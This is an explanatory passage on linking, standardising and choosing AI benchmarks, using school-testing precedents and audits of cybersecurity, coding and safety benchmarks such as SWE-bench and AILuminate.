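The closest precedent for linking AI benchmarks is an American dispute over school tests. In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests of reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested that statistical links between existing tests might make results comparable without a new test. Congress asked the National Research Council whether commercial and state tests could share a scale with one another and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of pupils' attainment. The council answered in *Uncommon Measures* (1999).

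The committee focused on reading tests for nine- and ten-year-olds and mathematics tests for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds. It counted a link as feasible only if people could draw valid conclusions from the linked scores at a reasonable cost. For example, the National Research Council pointed out that a formula could connect a reading test to a mathematics test, but nobody could interpret the result as a measure of reading.

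A 1998 study linked pupils' scores on state mathematics tests in four states to their NAEP results. The 95% confidence interval for a linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil predicted to score exactly at the average could be anywhere from about the 16th to the 84th percentile. Pupils with the same state score also had different expected NAEP results depending on their ethnic group and school district.

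A link between North Carolina's state test and NAEP was accurate enough to predict statewide averages. But it needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for individual pupils. The gap in the invented example above is at least two and a half times as large.

Small changes in procedure can also affect scores. NAEP changed several parts of its 1984 reading assessment for 1986, and the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Researchers later traced the anomaly to several very small effects, none of which could have caused it alone.

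Links also went out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. Schools faced consequences for state test results and had no similar reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, so teaching probably moved towards the content of the state tests. A conversion table made before that shift would overestimate later pupils' NAEP scores.

The committee concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' scores from all those tests on the NAEP scale. Linking fewer tests wouldn't help much unless they were very similar. When tests differed in content, format, margin of error, use or consequences, some limited interpretations of the linked scores might be defensible, but others would not. The committee took no position on whether the country should have national tests.

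These conclusions are strongest for individual pupils. Links often worked better for average scores, as in North Carolina. This is a problem for converting AI benchmark scores, because a buyer or regulator usually wants to know about one model.

### A link that worked

The National Research Council describes the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s as a model of how to develop a link between tests. Congress wanted to evaluate a federal school funding programme even though schools used different reading tests. Researchers put eight commercial tests, which accounted for almost 90% of the reading tests then used in the states, on the scale of one of them, the Metropolitan Achievement Test. Their conversion tables were accurate enough to give comparable scores for vocabulary and reading comprehension.

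The tests were already similar. Researchers had chosen reading partly because they expected reading tests to be easier to link than tests of other subjects. They also collected new data to link the tests instead of relying on published results. In the linking phase, 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils took part, and each pupil took two tests. Another 200,000 pupils took part in a phase that established national norms. The contract cost $1 million.

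The relationships between tests were similar for boys and girls but differed across racial groups. By the time of publication, the tests had changed so much that the tables were obsolete. Adding any new test would have meant repeating the procedure for it.

California later considered a similar scheme, in which districts could choose from a list of linked tests and schools could earn money for high scores. Many experts objected that commercial tests had become too different in content and format, and many feared that districts would pick the test that best matched what they already taught. The state dropped the plan and chose a single test for everyone.

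### Which conditions AI benchmarks meet

A table for converting scores between two AI benchmarks works only if both measure the same property with similar reliability, and if the relationship between their scores holds across model families and over time.

A shared label is weak evidence of a shared construct. The reliable persuasion tests examined by Dementaviciute and colleagues had an average correlation of only 0.25. Moses gives formulas for how much a correlation r reduces the uncertainty about a score on another test:

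reduction with projection = 1 − √(1 − r²)

reduction with a linear concordance = 1 − √(2 × (1 − r))

At a correlation of 0.25, projection reduces the uncertainty by about 3%. A concordance increases it, so the converted score would predict a model's score less accurately than the average score of all models would. This happens whenever the correlation is below 0.5. The persuasion figure is a rank correlation, so the calculation is approximate, but the reduction is far below the 50% that Dorans asked for.

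Low reliability can rule out a conversion table even when two tests measure the same thing. The most reliable bias test in the study by Guey and colleagues had a reliability of 0.57, so its expected correlation with even a perfectly reliable test of the same construct would be at most √0.57, or about 0.75.

Test-takers can also exploit unequal reliability. According to the National Research Council, testing specialists have long observed that a candidate who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable form, where a lucky high score is more likely. Suppose a regulator requires a score of 70 on either of two linked safety benchmarks, and a developer's model would average 65 on repeated testing. If the standard error is 2 points on one benchmark and 5 on the other, the model has less than a 1% chance of passing the first and about a 16% chance of passing the second.

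Evaluators can improve reliability by adding items, but they have less control over whether a link holds across model families. For example, Gemini models do unusually well on GeoBench, so a table that converts general test scores to GeoBench scores would need a separate column for them. Such differences are hard to measure because there are few models. The Anchor Test Study had about 5,000 pupils in each linking group, while Desai and colleagues had 53 models in total, many of them related. A table built from so few models can change noticeably when one is removed.

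Links between AI benchmarks can also go out of date faster than links between school tests. If one benchmark's questions leak into training data while another's stay private, scores on the first will rise without a matching gain on the second. Saturation makes a link less useful too, because a conversion table can't recover differences between models that the saturated test no longer detects.

Stability across model families and over time is probably the condition that fails most often, since it can fail even when both tests measure the same ability well. The Rosetta Stone method has the same problem, because it also predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others.

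Conversion is more likely to work between successive editions of one benchmark. Publishers of school tests routinely link a new edition to the old one so that schools can compare results across the change. When Virginia moved to a different publisher's test in 1997, a sample of 596 pupils took both versions of the mathematics test for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds, and their scores correlated at 0.81. The link predicted the statewide results well, although individual districts varied substantially. The maker of an AI benchmark could likewise run a varied set of models on both editions and publish a dated conversion table. The table would be most useful for models that developers have withdrawn, because nobody can run them on the new edition.

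### Rating the items instead of comparing the models

Every conversion described so far depends on which models took the tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this dependence in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating what each item demands. An evaluator can then compare two benchmarks whose items are rated on the same scales, even if no model has taken both.

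Their 18 scales run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and its volume, both of which can make it harder without requiring more of those abilities. Unusual items can be harder because a model may have memorised familiar ones. Ten simple additions that must all be right are harder than one, but they require no better grasp of arithmetic. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

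Each scale has a written rubric with three example items per level. In one possible item, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item could be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They report that its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

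To measure a new AI model, an evaluator runs it on these items and plots its success rate against the demand level on each of the 18 scales. Each curve gives an ability estimate that doesn't depend on how other models did. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

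To make predictions more accurate, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate a model's chance of success from an item's ratings. In tests on 15 language models, it predicted success on individual items better than predictors based on numerical representations of the text or on a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the training data, where conversion tables work worst.

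The ratings can also help an evaluator check whether two benchmarks measure the same construct before linking them. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lacked items at some levels of the ability they were meant to measure, or also required other abilities. If one "reasoning" benchmark mostly requires specialist knowledge and another mostly logic, no table will convert scores between them reliably.

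The approach depends on the rubrics and the language model that applies them instead of on the tested models. The abilities come largely from research on humans and animals, so an item rated as demanding may be easy for a machine. The 15 models came from only three families, so it is uncertain how well the predictions would hold for models built differently. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales not to saturate, but the top level groups together all items rated 5 or above, and evaluators would need finer levels to separate models that succeed on most of them.

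Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for traits that affect safety or fairness. These scales would need a different kind of rubric. If an item about a loan application requires a certain level of arithmetic, a model that fails it may lack that skill. But a model that treats two equally qualified applicants differently may be fully able to treat them alike, so rating the item's difficulty would not explain the failure.

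## Running different benchmarks under the same procedure

Averages, common scales and conversion tables all rely on existing scores. If one benchmark's software cut off a model's answers and another's didn't, no later calculation can reliably separate the effect of the cutoff from a lack of ability. Evaluators can rerun the benchmarks with the same prompts, settings, tools and scoring rules before they try to merge the results. The benchmarks still have separate questions and results.

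Rerunning two benchmarks under the same procedure can also help explain why their results disagreed. If they now agree much better, their different set-ups caused much of the original disagreement. If they still disagree, the cause is more likely to be noise or a difference in what the questions measure.

### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks comprising 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They checked every stage between the questions and the final score, and where possible changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. They then reran everything under their own harness, which kept the same questions and answer keys but standardised nine settings wherever a benchmark's purpose allowed it.

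The original procedure was often unclear. Of the 72 settings checked (nine for each of eight benchmarks), the documentation left 36 undefined, and the published code or examples contradicted the documentation on another eight. Two teams could therefore run the same benchmark differently without either making a mistake.

Some settings stopped a model from answering. RedSage-Bench ends each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it was cut off before it answered and scored 0%. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish, it scored 85.9%. SecEval limits answers to five tokens (words or parts of words), but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the scoring software gave the model 0.3% for letters it happened to find in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

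Scoring rules had effects just as large. In one CTI-Bench task, models match software flaws to categories of weakness. Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only two of the 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark ignores unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. RedSage-Bench applies several scoring rules to the same answers, with none marked as official. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its whole answer had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did.

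These are the extreme cases, and several of the faults affected just one model. Changing how answers were extracted changed the score of a typical affected model by only 1.3 percentage points. But the combined changes moved nine of the ten models at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The Spearman correlation between the original and standardised rankings was 0.73 for CyberMetric, the least affected benchmark, and -0.47 for MMLU-CS, a set of 100 security questions. Resampling the questions showed that chance in question selection could not explain the large moves.

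### Did the common procedure restore agreement?

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench share several kinds of task, and Berriche and colleagues identify two on which the benchmarks rank models differently. In one, models rate the severity of a software vulnerability from its description, and in the other they name the group behind an attack. The Kendall correlation between the benchmarks' rankings is only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Berriche and colleagues explain the disagreement largely by incompatible scoring.

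Different scoring rules could plausibly explain why the two benchmarks disagree on attribution. CTI-Bench gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench accepts only the right one (or, in the standardised version, another name for it). The more generous rule raised scores on CTI-Bench by up to 30 points, and by very different amounts for different models. For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error into a percentage, so higher is better. This conversion doesn't change the order of the models, so it can't explain a correlation of 0.29 once both scales point the same way.

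Berriche and colleagues don't report how well the matching tasks agree before and after standardisation. By a rough calculation from their published scores, Kendall's correlation rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5 for attribution but falls from about 0.6 to about 0.3 for severity. The 0.29 they report for severity therefore seems to describe the standardised scores. The higher original figure isn't more trustworthy, because AthenaBench's scoring left out severity ratings that it couldn't read. Both changes are imprecise because there are only ten models. The audit supports the claim that procedure changes rankings much better than the claim that a common procedure makes benchmarks agree.

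Berriche and colleagues also found that a single component explained 95.25% of the variance in the table of 23 tasks and ten models. They conclude that most of the tasks capture the same broad performance dimension. This seems hard to reconcile with such weak agreement on severity and attribution, but it may result from how they prepared the table. They describe standardising its columns, which appear to be the models. In that case, the component could mostly reflect that the same tasks are easy or hard for all the models. Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 10 on three tasks and model B scores 85, 55 and 12. Their scores correlate at more than 0.99, although A leads on one task and B on the other two. A figure of 95% calculated in this way is therefore weak evidence that the tasks rank models alike.

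### Two harnesses, two scores

Some differences between procedures are faults, such as SecEval's five-token limit, but others are choices with no neutral option. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can let the model write its answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with written answers, but with probabilities they scored 86.6% and 59.2%, so the choice of method determines which model ranks higher. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities, so written answers are often the only method that works for every model.

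The choice matters even more for agents, because their harness also manages memory and tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two September 2026 scores for the model on the same tasks. With the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

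The 37-point gap is larger than most differences between leading models on other benchmarks. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, about 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the Standard harness. News reports, including TNW's, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

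The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way. But a customer whose software preserves the model's reasoning will get a result closer to the adapter's, and would underestimate the model if they relied on the common harness. Reporting both scores, each labelled with its harness, serves both purposes.

### Giving every model the same preparation

One developer may also have trained its model on thousands of questions in a benchmark's style, while another used none. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". It can make one family of models look better than another even if no answers have leaked. The researchers propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it, so that all have similar preparation.

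Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model on the training questions for five passes at each of three learning rates. They kept the version that did best on separate validation questions and scored it on the test questions. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

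After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models, the average Kendall correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and 274 of the 276 pairs agreed more closely than when the models were tested as released. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had been the greatest outlier and improved most, with its average correlation with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

Much of the new agreement is between benchmarks of different constructs. After fine-tuning, tests of language understanding correlated on average at 0.75 with one another and 0.76 with tests of question answering, so the scores show convergence but hardly any discrimination between the two constructs. Mathematics was an exception, with a correlation of 0.84 between its two benchmarks and 0.66 to 0.77 with other categories, though the 0.84 comes from a single pair. A single component explained 86% of the variation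 in all the scores. Equal preparation seems mainly to reveal general capability, which makes it easier to tell which model is stronger but harder to say that a reasoning test measures reasoning.

The sample probably helped too, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmark rankings agree more easily when models differ so much in size. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. That is reasonable for a first study, but it removes some cases in which the method might have failed.

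The main objection is that the procedure measures a model's potential after training, while most people use a model as its developer released it. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. They present their method as a complement, mainly for people choosing a model to adapt, although their institute's summary recommends making it a default part of benchmarking. Potential should matter to a hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records, but not much to one that will use a commercial chatbot unchanged.

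The method also requires suitable training questions and access to the model, which rules out many benchmarks and some commercial models. It is poorly suited to safety tests. A model fine-tuned on the answers to a bias quiz may stop choosing stereotypes in the quiz, but its score would then show how well it learned the quiz rather than how the released model treats people.

### Keeping a record of the procedure

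Common software makes it easier to apply one procedure to many benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran all 24 of their benchmarks with lm-eval-harness, an open package with a large collection of language-model tests. Berriche and colleagues released their own harness, Sayf-Eval, for cybersecurity. Using the same package doesn't guarantee the same procedure, because users can still change its settings, so they also need to publish how they ran the tests.

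Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format and a public repository for evaluation results. Berriche and colleagues publish their results there, and Sayf-Eval can export overall scores in this format along with details of the procedure. Those details would let a reader see, for instance, that one score excludes unreadable answers and another counts them as wrong.

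Correcting that difference requires more than overall scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result for every question whenever law and ethics allow. The paper comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. For each answer, OpenEval stores the original question, the input the model received, the model's settings, its response and one or more scores. Because the question and the input are stored separately, readers can check whether two teams worded the same question differently.

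An evaluator who has the models' full answers can apply a new scoring rule without running the models again. Berriche and colleagues did this to compare scoring rules on identical answers. Rescoring doesn't help with settings that affect what a model writes. If the software stopped Qwen3.6 before it reached an answer, for example, the evaluator has to rerun it. On five of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, differences in how models produced their answers reordered the rankings more than differences in how the software read those answers.

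Converting old results to a common format doesn't change the procedures that produced them. Two tests in the same archive may have used different prompts, although the archive makes this easier to notice. Publishing questions is also risky because developers may train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats this risk as manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked scores. Berriche and colleagues were more cautious and left question-level content out of their export.

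### Official guidance and joint tests

Public bodies have also begun to work on common procedures. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, deals with assessing the quality of generative AI systems that answer text prompts with text. Guidance on good practice can make results easier to interpret, but two evaluators could both follow it and still use different harnesses.

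An international network of government AI institutes has run joint tests. In its first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents and focused more on testing methods than on the models' results. Unlike a written document, joint tests can show whether teams that believe they are following the same procedure get the same scores.

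### What a common procedure leaves unsolved

Running tests of different things under the same procedure doesn't make their results agree. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine persuasion tests that already shared a set-up, and the best model still differed from test to test.

A harness also can't correct a wrong answer key, whatever prompt or scoring software it uses. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between models and the key to flag suspicious questions, then had an automated system check 998 of them against outside sources. The system confirmed errors in 238. Because the questions were picked for being suspicious, this proportion can't be taken as the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

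Identical conditions can also narrow what a test covers. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran 200 real requests from users of a commercial science agent on nine models under identical conditions. It kept only the 178 that every model completed, because some models decline certain requests and the averages would otherwise have covered different tasks. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the requests on which models differed in their willingness to help. The models also ran without the databases and scientific skills of the company's own product, so the scores don't measure what its customers receive.

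A more serious danger is that one mistake in a common procedure affects every benchmark. Suppose model A scores 70 on one test and 74 on another, while model B scores 78 and 70, so the tests rank them in opposite orders. If a new common harness cuts off B's longer answers and lowers its score by 15 points on each test, B's scores become 63 and 55. A now ranks first on both tests, and an evaluator who judged the harness by how well the tests agree would count the error as an improvement. With separate procedures, a fault in one would at least have shown up as a disagreement between the tests.

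A shared judge carries the same risk. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade the answers in all 23 tasks, although it was also one of the models they tested. To check its grading, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the other nine models' answers on 22 of the tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the answers, and the rankings were nearly the same. Human reviewers found GPT-5.4's verdict correct in 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases. GPT-5.4 had also misread the expected format of one true-or-false task, which Berriche and colleagues corrected before calculating the scores. These results are reassuring for short answers with a known solution.

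Judges are less consistent when there is no answer key. The requests in K-Bench were open-ended, and three language models graded the results out of 10. The judges largely agreed on the order of the models but not on the level of the scores. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models averaged at least 8, the threshold for acceptable work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score when averaged across the three judges, but two of them ranked Claude Opus 5 first. With only one judge, Brueckner and colleagues would have had a clear winner and no sign that the result depended on which judge they chose.

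Evaluators can look for shared errors by running some of the models under a second harness, with different software and a different judge. They should also report how many of each model's answers the software couldn't read. In the cybersecurity audit, that number alone would have revealed the problem with Gemma-4's score of 100%.

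## Choosing or building one standard benchmark

A common harness controls how models take a test, but developers can still choose which tests to report. Suppose a model has the same expected score on five tests of one property, each with a standard error of 3 points, and its developer publishes only the best result. On average, the published score will be about 3.5 points too high by chance alone. If everyone reported one agreed benchmark, developers could no longer do this, and users could compare any two models directly.

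MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, argues for a standard benchmark for AI safety. Its executive director, Rebecca Weiss, says in TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* that companies adopting AI have "no common, trusted means of comparing model risk".

A shared test also lets its backers pool their money. MLCommons' leaders wrote in IEEE Spectrum in April 2024 that a good human rating of one response often costs tens of dollars, and that a thorough test might need tens of thousands of prompts. At $20 each, 10,000 ratings would cost $200,000 for a single model. MLCommons' leaders also argued that measurement drives improvement, noting that AI training became more than 50 times faster after they began measuring it in 2018. But chip makers already had strong commercial reasons to build faster hardware,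 so the figure doesn't show how much the benchmark contributed.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further in 2026 and called for a standards body to develop and regularly update tests for the most capable models. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, he wants a US-led body modelled on FINRA, through which the American finance industry regulates itself under government oversight. Developers would share new models with the body 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. ITPro doubts that foreign companies would submit to American approval, and China has called for a global organisation open to all countries. The scheme would also use benchmarks to determine which models it covers, which could give some developers a reason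 to score low.

To get a single standard, a field can pick one of its existing benchmarks, merge several of them, or build a new one.

### Picking the best existing benchmark

One way to choose a standard benchmark is to use the BenchBench leaderboard, which ranks benchmarks by how closely their results agree with those of a reference group. By default, it compares each benchmark with the combined results of a group of general-purpose benchmarks, using random sets of 20 models, but users can choose a different group. Perlitz and colleagues suggest that agreement could also help people decide when to retire an old benchmark, since the abilities people expect of models change.

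Ranking tests by their agreement with other tests is circular, because the result depends on which other tests exist. Suppose three multiple-choice tests of bias correlate with one another at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.3 with a test that grades free-form writing. The average agreement is 0.63 for each multiple-choice test and 0.30 for the writing test, so the writing test ranks last. Other teams then publish three more writing tests, which correlate at 0.8 with the first and with one another, and at 0.3 with the multiple-choice tests. The average is now 0.55 for each writing test and 0.47 for each multiple-choice test, so the writing tests rank first, although none of the original tests has changed.

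A test of something new would also do badly on such a leaderboard. Perlitz and colleagues accept that careful design by experts may be better evidence of quality in these cases.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) checked how well developers had built and documented their benchmarks. They drew up 46 criteria from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. The criteria include whether domain experts took part, whether the code works, and whether users can report problems. At least two team members scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and had to agree on the result.

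MMLU had the lowest average score, 5.5. The science test GPQA scored 11.0, just above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. Developers had been reporting both without mentioning the difference in quality. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results.

These criteria are minimum standards for how well a benchmark is made. Reuel and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to judge whether a benchmark measures what it claims to, so a well-documented test of the wrong thing could score highly. All the criteria have equal weight, so benchmark makers could raise their scores by meeting the easy ones. Even a well-made test can soon stop being useful, and models have already saturated GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

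Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, combined agreement with two other measures. They ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. Agreement is a benchmark's average Kendall correlation with the others in its field, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Discriminability is higher when the models' scores are more spread out. Capability alignment falls each time a smaller model answers a question that a larger model from the same family gets wrong. The overall score is

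quality = 0.3 × agreement + 0.3 × discriminability + 0.4 × capability alignment

AIME 2024, the mathematics competition, had the highest quality score, 0.79, even though it had the lowest agreement of all 15 benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52). After rescaling, agreement ranges only from 0.76 to 0.90, so differences in agreement change the quality score by at most 0.04.

AIME may rank first partly because of the formula. The competition has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and any gap above 2 points counts as meaningful in the discriminability measure. A short test can therefore appear to separate models well by luck. Hard tests also tend to score well on capability alignment, because a small model that gets almost nothing right has few chances to beat a larger one.

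Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular, and they added the other two measures partly because those don't depend on other tests. But capability alignment assumes that larger models are better. That is reasonable for mathematics, but if larger models turned out to be more biased than smaller ones, a bias test that correctly detected this would score worse on the measure.

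Researchers can check an agreement-based method against an outside standard, if one exists. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) looks for faulty questions by measuring how well results on each question fit with results on the others. The paper tests this method on three AI benchmarks and two human tests that already had lists of faulty questions, and reports that it found them as well as or better than established methods. A similar list of valid and invalid bias tests would be much harder to compile, because people disagree about what bias is.

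### A coding standard that failed twice

SWE-bench Verified became almost a standard without any formal decision. Developers across the industry reported scores on its 500 problems, which OpenAI had selected from 1,699 after three experts reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own is a key part of one of the risk levels in the company's safety framework, so faults in the test could affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

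In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 hard problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests demanded a particular solution, and 18.8% of the 138 problems had tests for functions that the problem description didn't mention.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tests would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a detail that the tests required but the problem description left out. It had apparently memorised this detail from the software's release notes.

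OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement the company had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 problems broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Software engineers, five for each problem, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

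The best models had reached a score of 80.3%. If 30% of the problems are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken problems. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The earlier audit would have missed most of these faults because it looked only at problems that a model often failed. Such faults can change the ranking as well as the scores if some models write incomplete repairs more often than others.

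OpenAI recommended, audited and abandoned these benchmarks while selling models that it tested on them. It published detailed evidence, but other organisations didn't have to follow its advice. Epoch AI still has a page for *SWE-bench Verified*, labelled "Flawed", and uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI has not named another public benchmark to replace SWE-bench Pro, and hopes that experienced software developers will write new ones specifically for testing models.

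### Merging old datasets

Researchers who study factual consistency merged their tests instead of choosing one. A summary is factually consistent if its source document supports everything in it. The tests evaluate automatic checkers on summaries that people have already labelled as consistent or not.

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) introduces AggreFact, which combines nine datasets that label factual errors in summaries, though their labels did not match. For FRANK, described in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), annotators decided whether each sentence was factual and, if it was not, chose an error type from the dataset's own list. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, also studied errors in individual words and in the relations between them. They found that the kinds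 of error differed significantly between datasets.

Labels like these can be merged only at the level of detail of the least detailed dataset. A dataset with a label for each sentence can supply one for the whole summary, if a single wrong sentence is enough to make the summary inconsistent. A verdict on the whole summary can't be converted into sentence labels, because it doesn't show which sentence was wrong. For the datasets with detailed labels, AggreFact maps the various error types to one list, which separates, for example, errors that misrepresent the source from those that add something new.

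After relabelling, the mix of error types still differed between datasets, even when they covered summaries by the same summarisation models, possibly because the annotators had applied different standards. Annotators also make mistakes within a single dataset. The FRANK paper cites earlier work in which agreement between three crowd workers and experts was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. With more than nine workers, it rose to 0.74 at most.

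AggreFact's merged data records which model wrote each summary, so the summaries can be grouped by generation of model. Nine recent checkers performed very differently across these groups. Without that record, only the average would have been visible, and it would have hidden these differences. Much of the recent progress was on summaries by older models that few people still used. No checker was best for every group and every type of error.

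*MiniCheck* (2024) introduces a successor, LLM-AggreFact, which extends the approach to text written by large language models. Each item is a claim, a document and a yes-or-no label for whether the document supports the claim. A checker's score is the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims. With plain accuracy, a checker that approved everything would score 90% on a dataset in which 90% of the claims were supported. Using this common test, the researchers showed that a small checker with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost.

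The yes-or-no label makes such comparisons simple but drops the error types that made AggreFact informative. Merging also carries over the old datasets' faults, and developers may already have trained models on the public items. It works best when the datasets were built to answer nearly the same question. A stereotype quiz and a test of loan advice have no common label, so a score on their combined items would only be an average of two different measurements.

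### Standards built by a consortium

Computer makers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when each could advertise whichever speed test suited its machines. In 1988, several of them founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body that publishes common tests with rules for running them and reporting the results. It has replaced its processor tests several times as hardware and software improved.

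MLPerf, from which MLCommons grew, did the same for AI hardware. One of its test suites measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. MLPerf's *Press Releases* (2019) list more than 40 companies, as well as university researchers, as backers. The second round of results used a revised version of the tests. Companies still take part. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports 24 submitters for the most popular test of how fast systems run trained models. In some settings, the best systems had improved by up to 50% in six months.

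Speed is much easier to standardise than safety. Rival chip makers may argue about which tasks to time, but they agree on how to compare the times. MLCommons' leaders admit in IEEE Spectrum that safety is "inherently subjective, contextual, and contested", and that no single measure satisfies everyone for every use.

AILuminate is MLCommons's attempt at a safety standard. A trial version appeared in April 2024 and version 1.0 in December. The working group behind it includes academics, civil society representatives, and technical experts from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* says the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, helped with the design. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase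 and colleagues (2025) call the result the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products.

The test covers twelve categories of hazard, in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
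- Contextual hazards, which may be acceptable in some products: sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice.

Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts. MLCommons keeps half of them secret for official tests and lets developers practise on the rest. Each test consists of one prompt and one response. MLCommons judges the responses with an evaluator it built by combining and fine-tuning several open safety models. Human raters would be too expensive for this many responses, and a search for forbidden words would misjudge the subtle ones.

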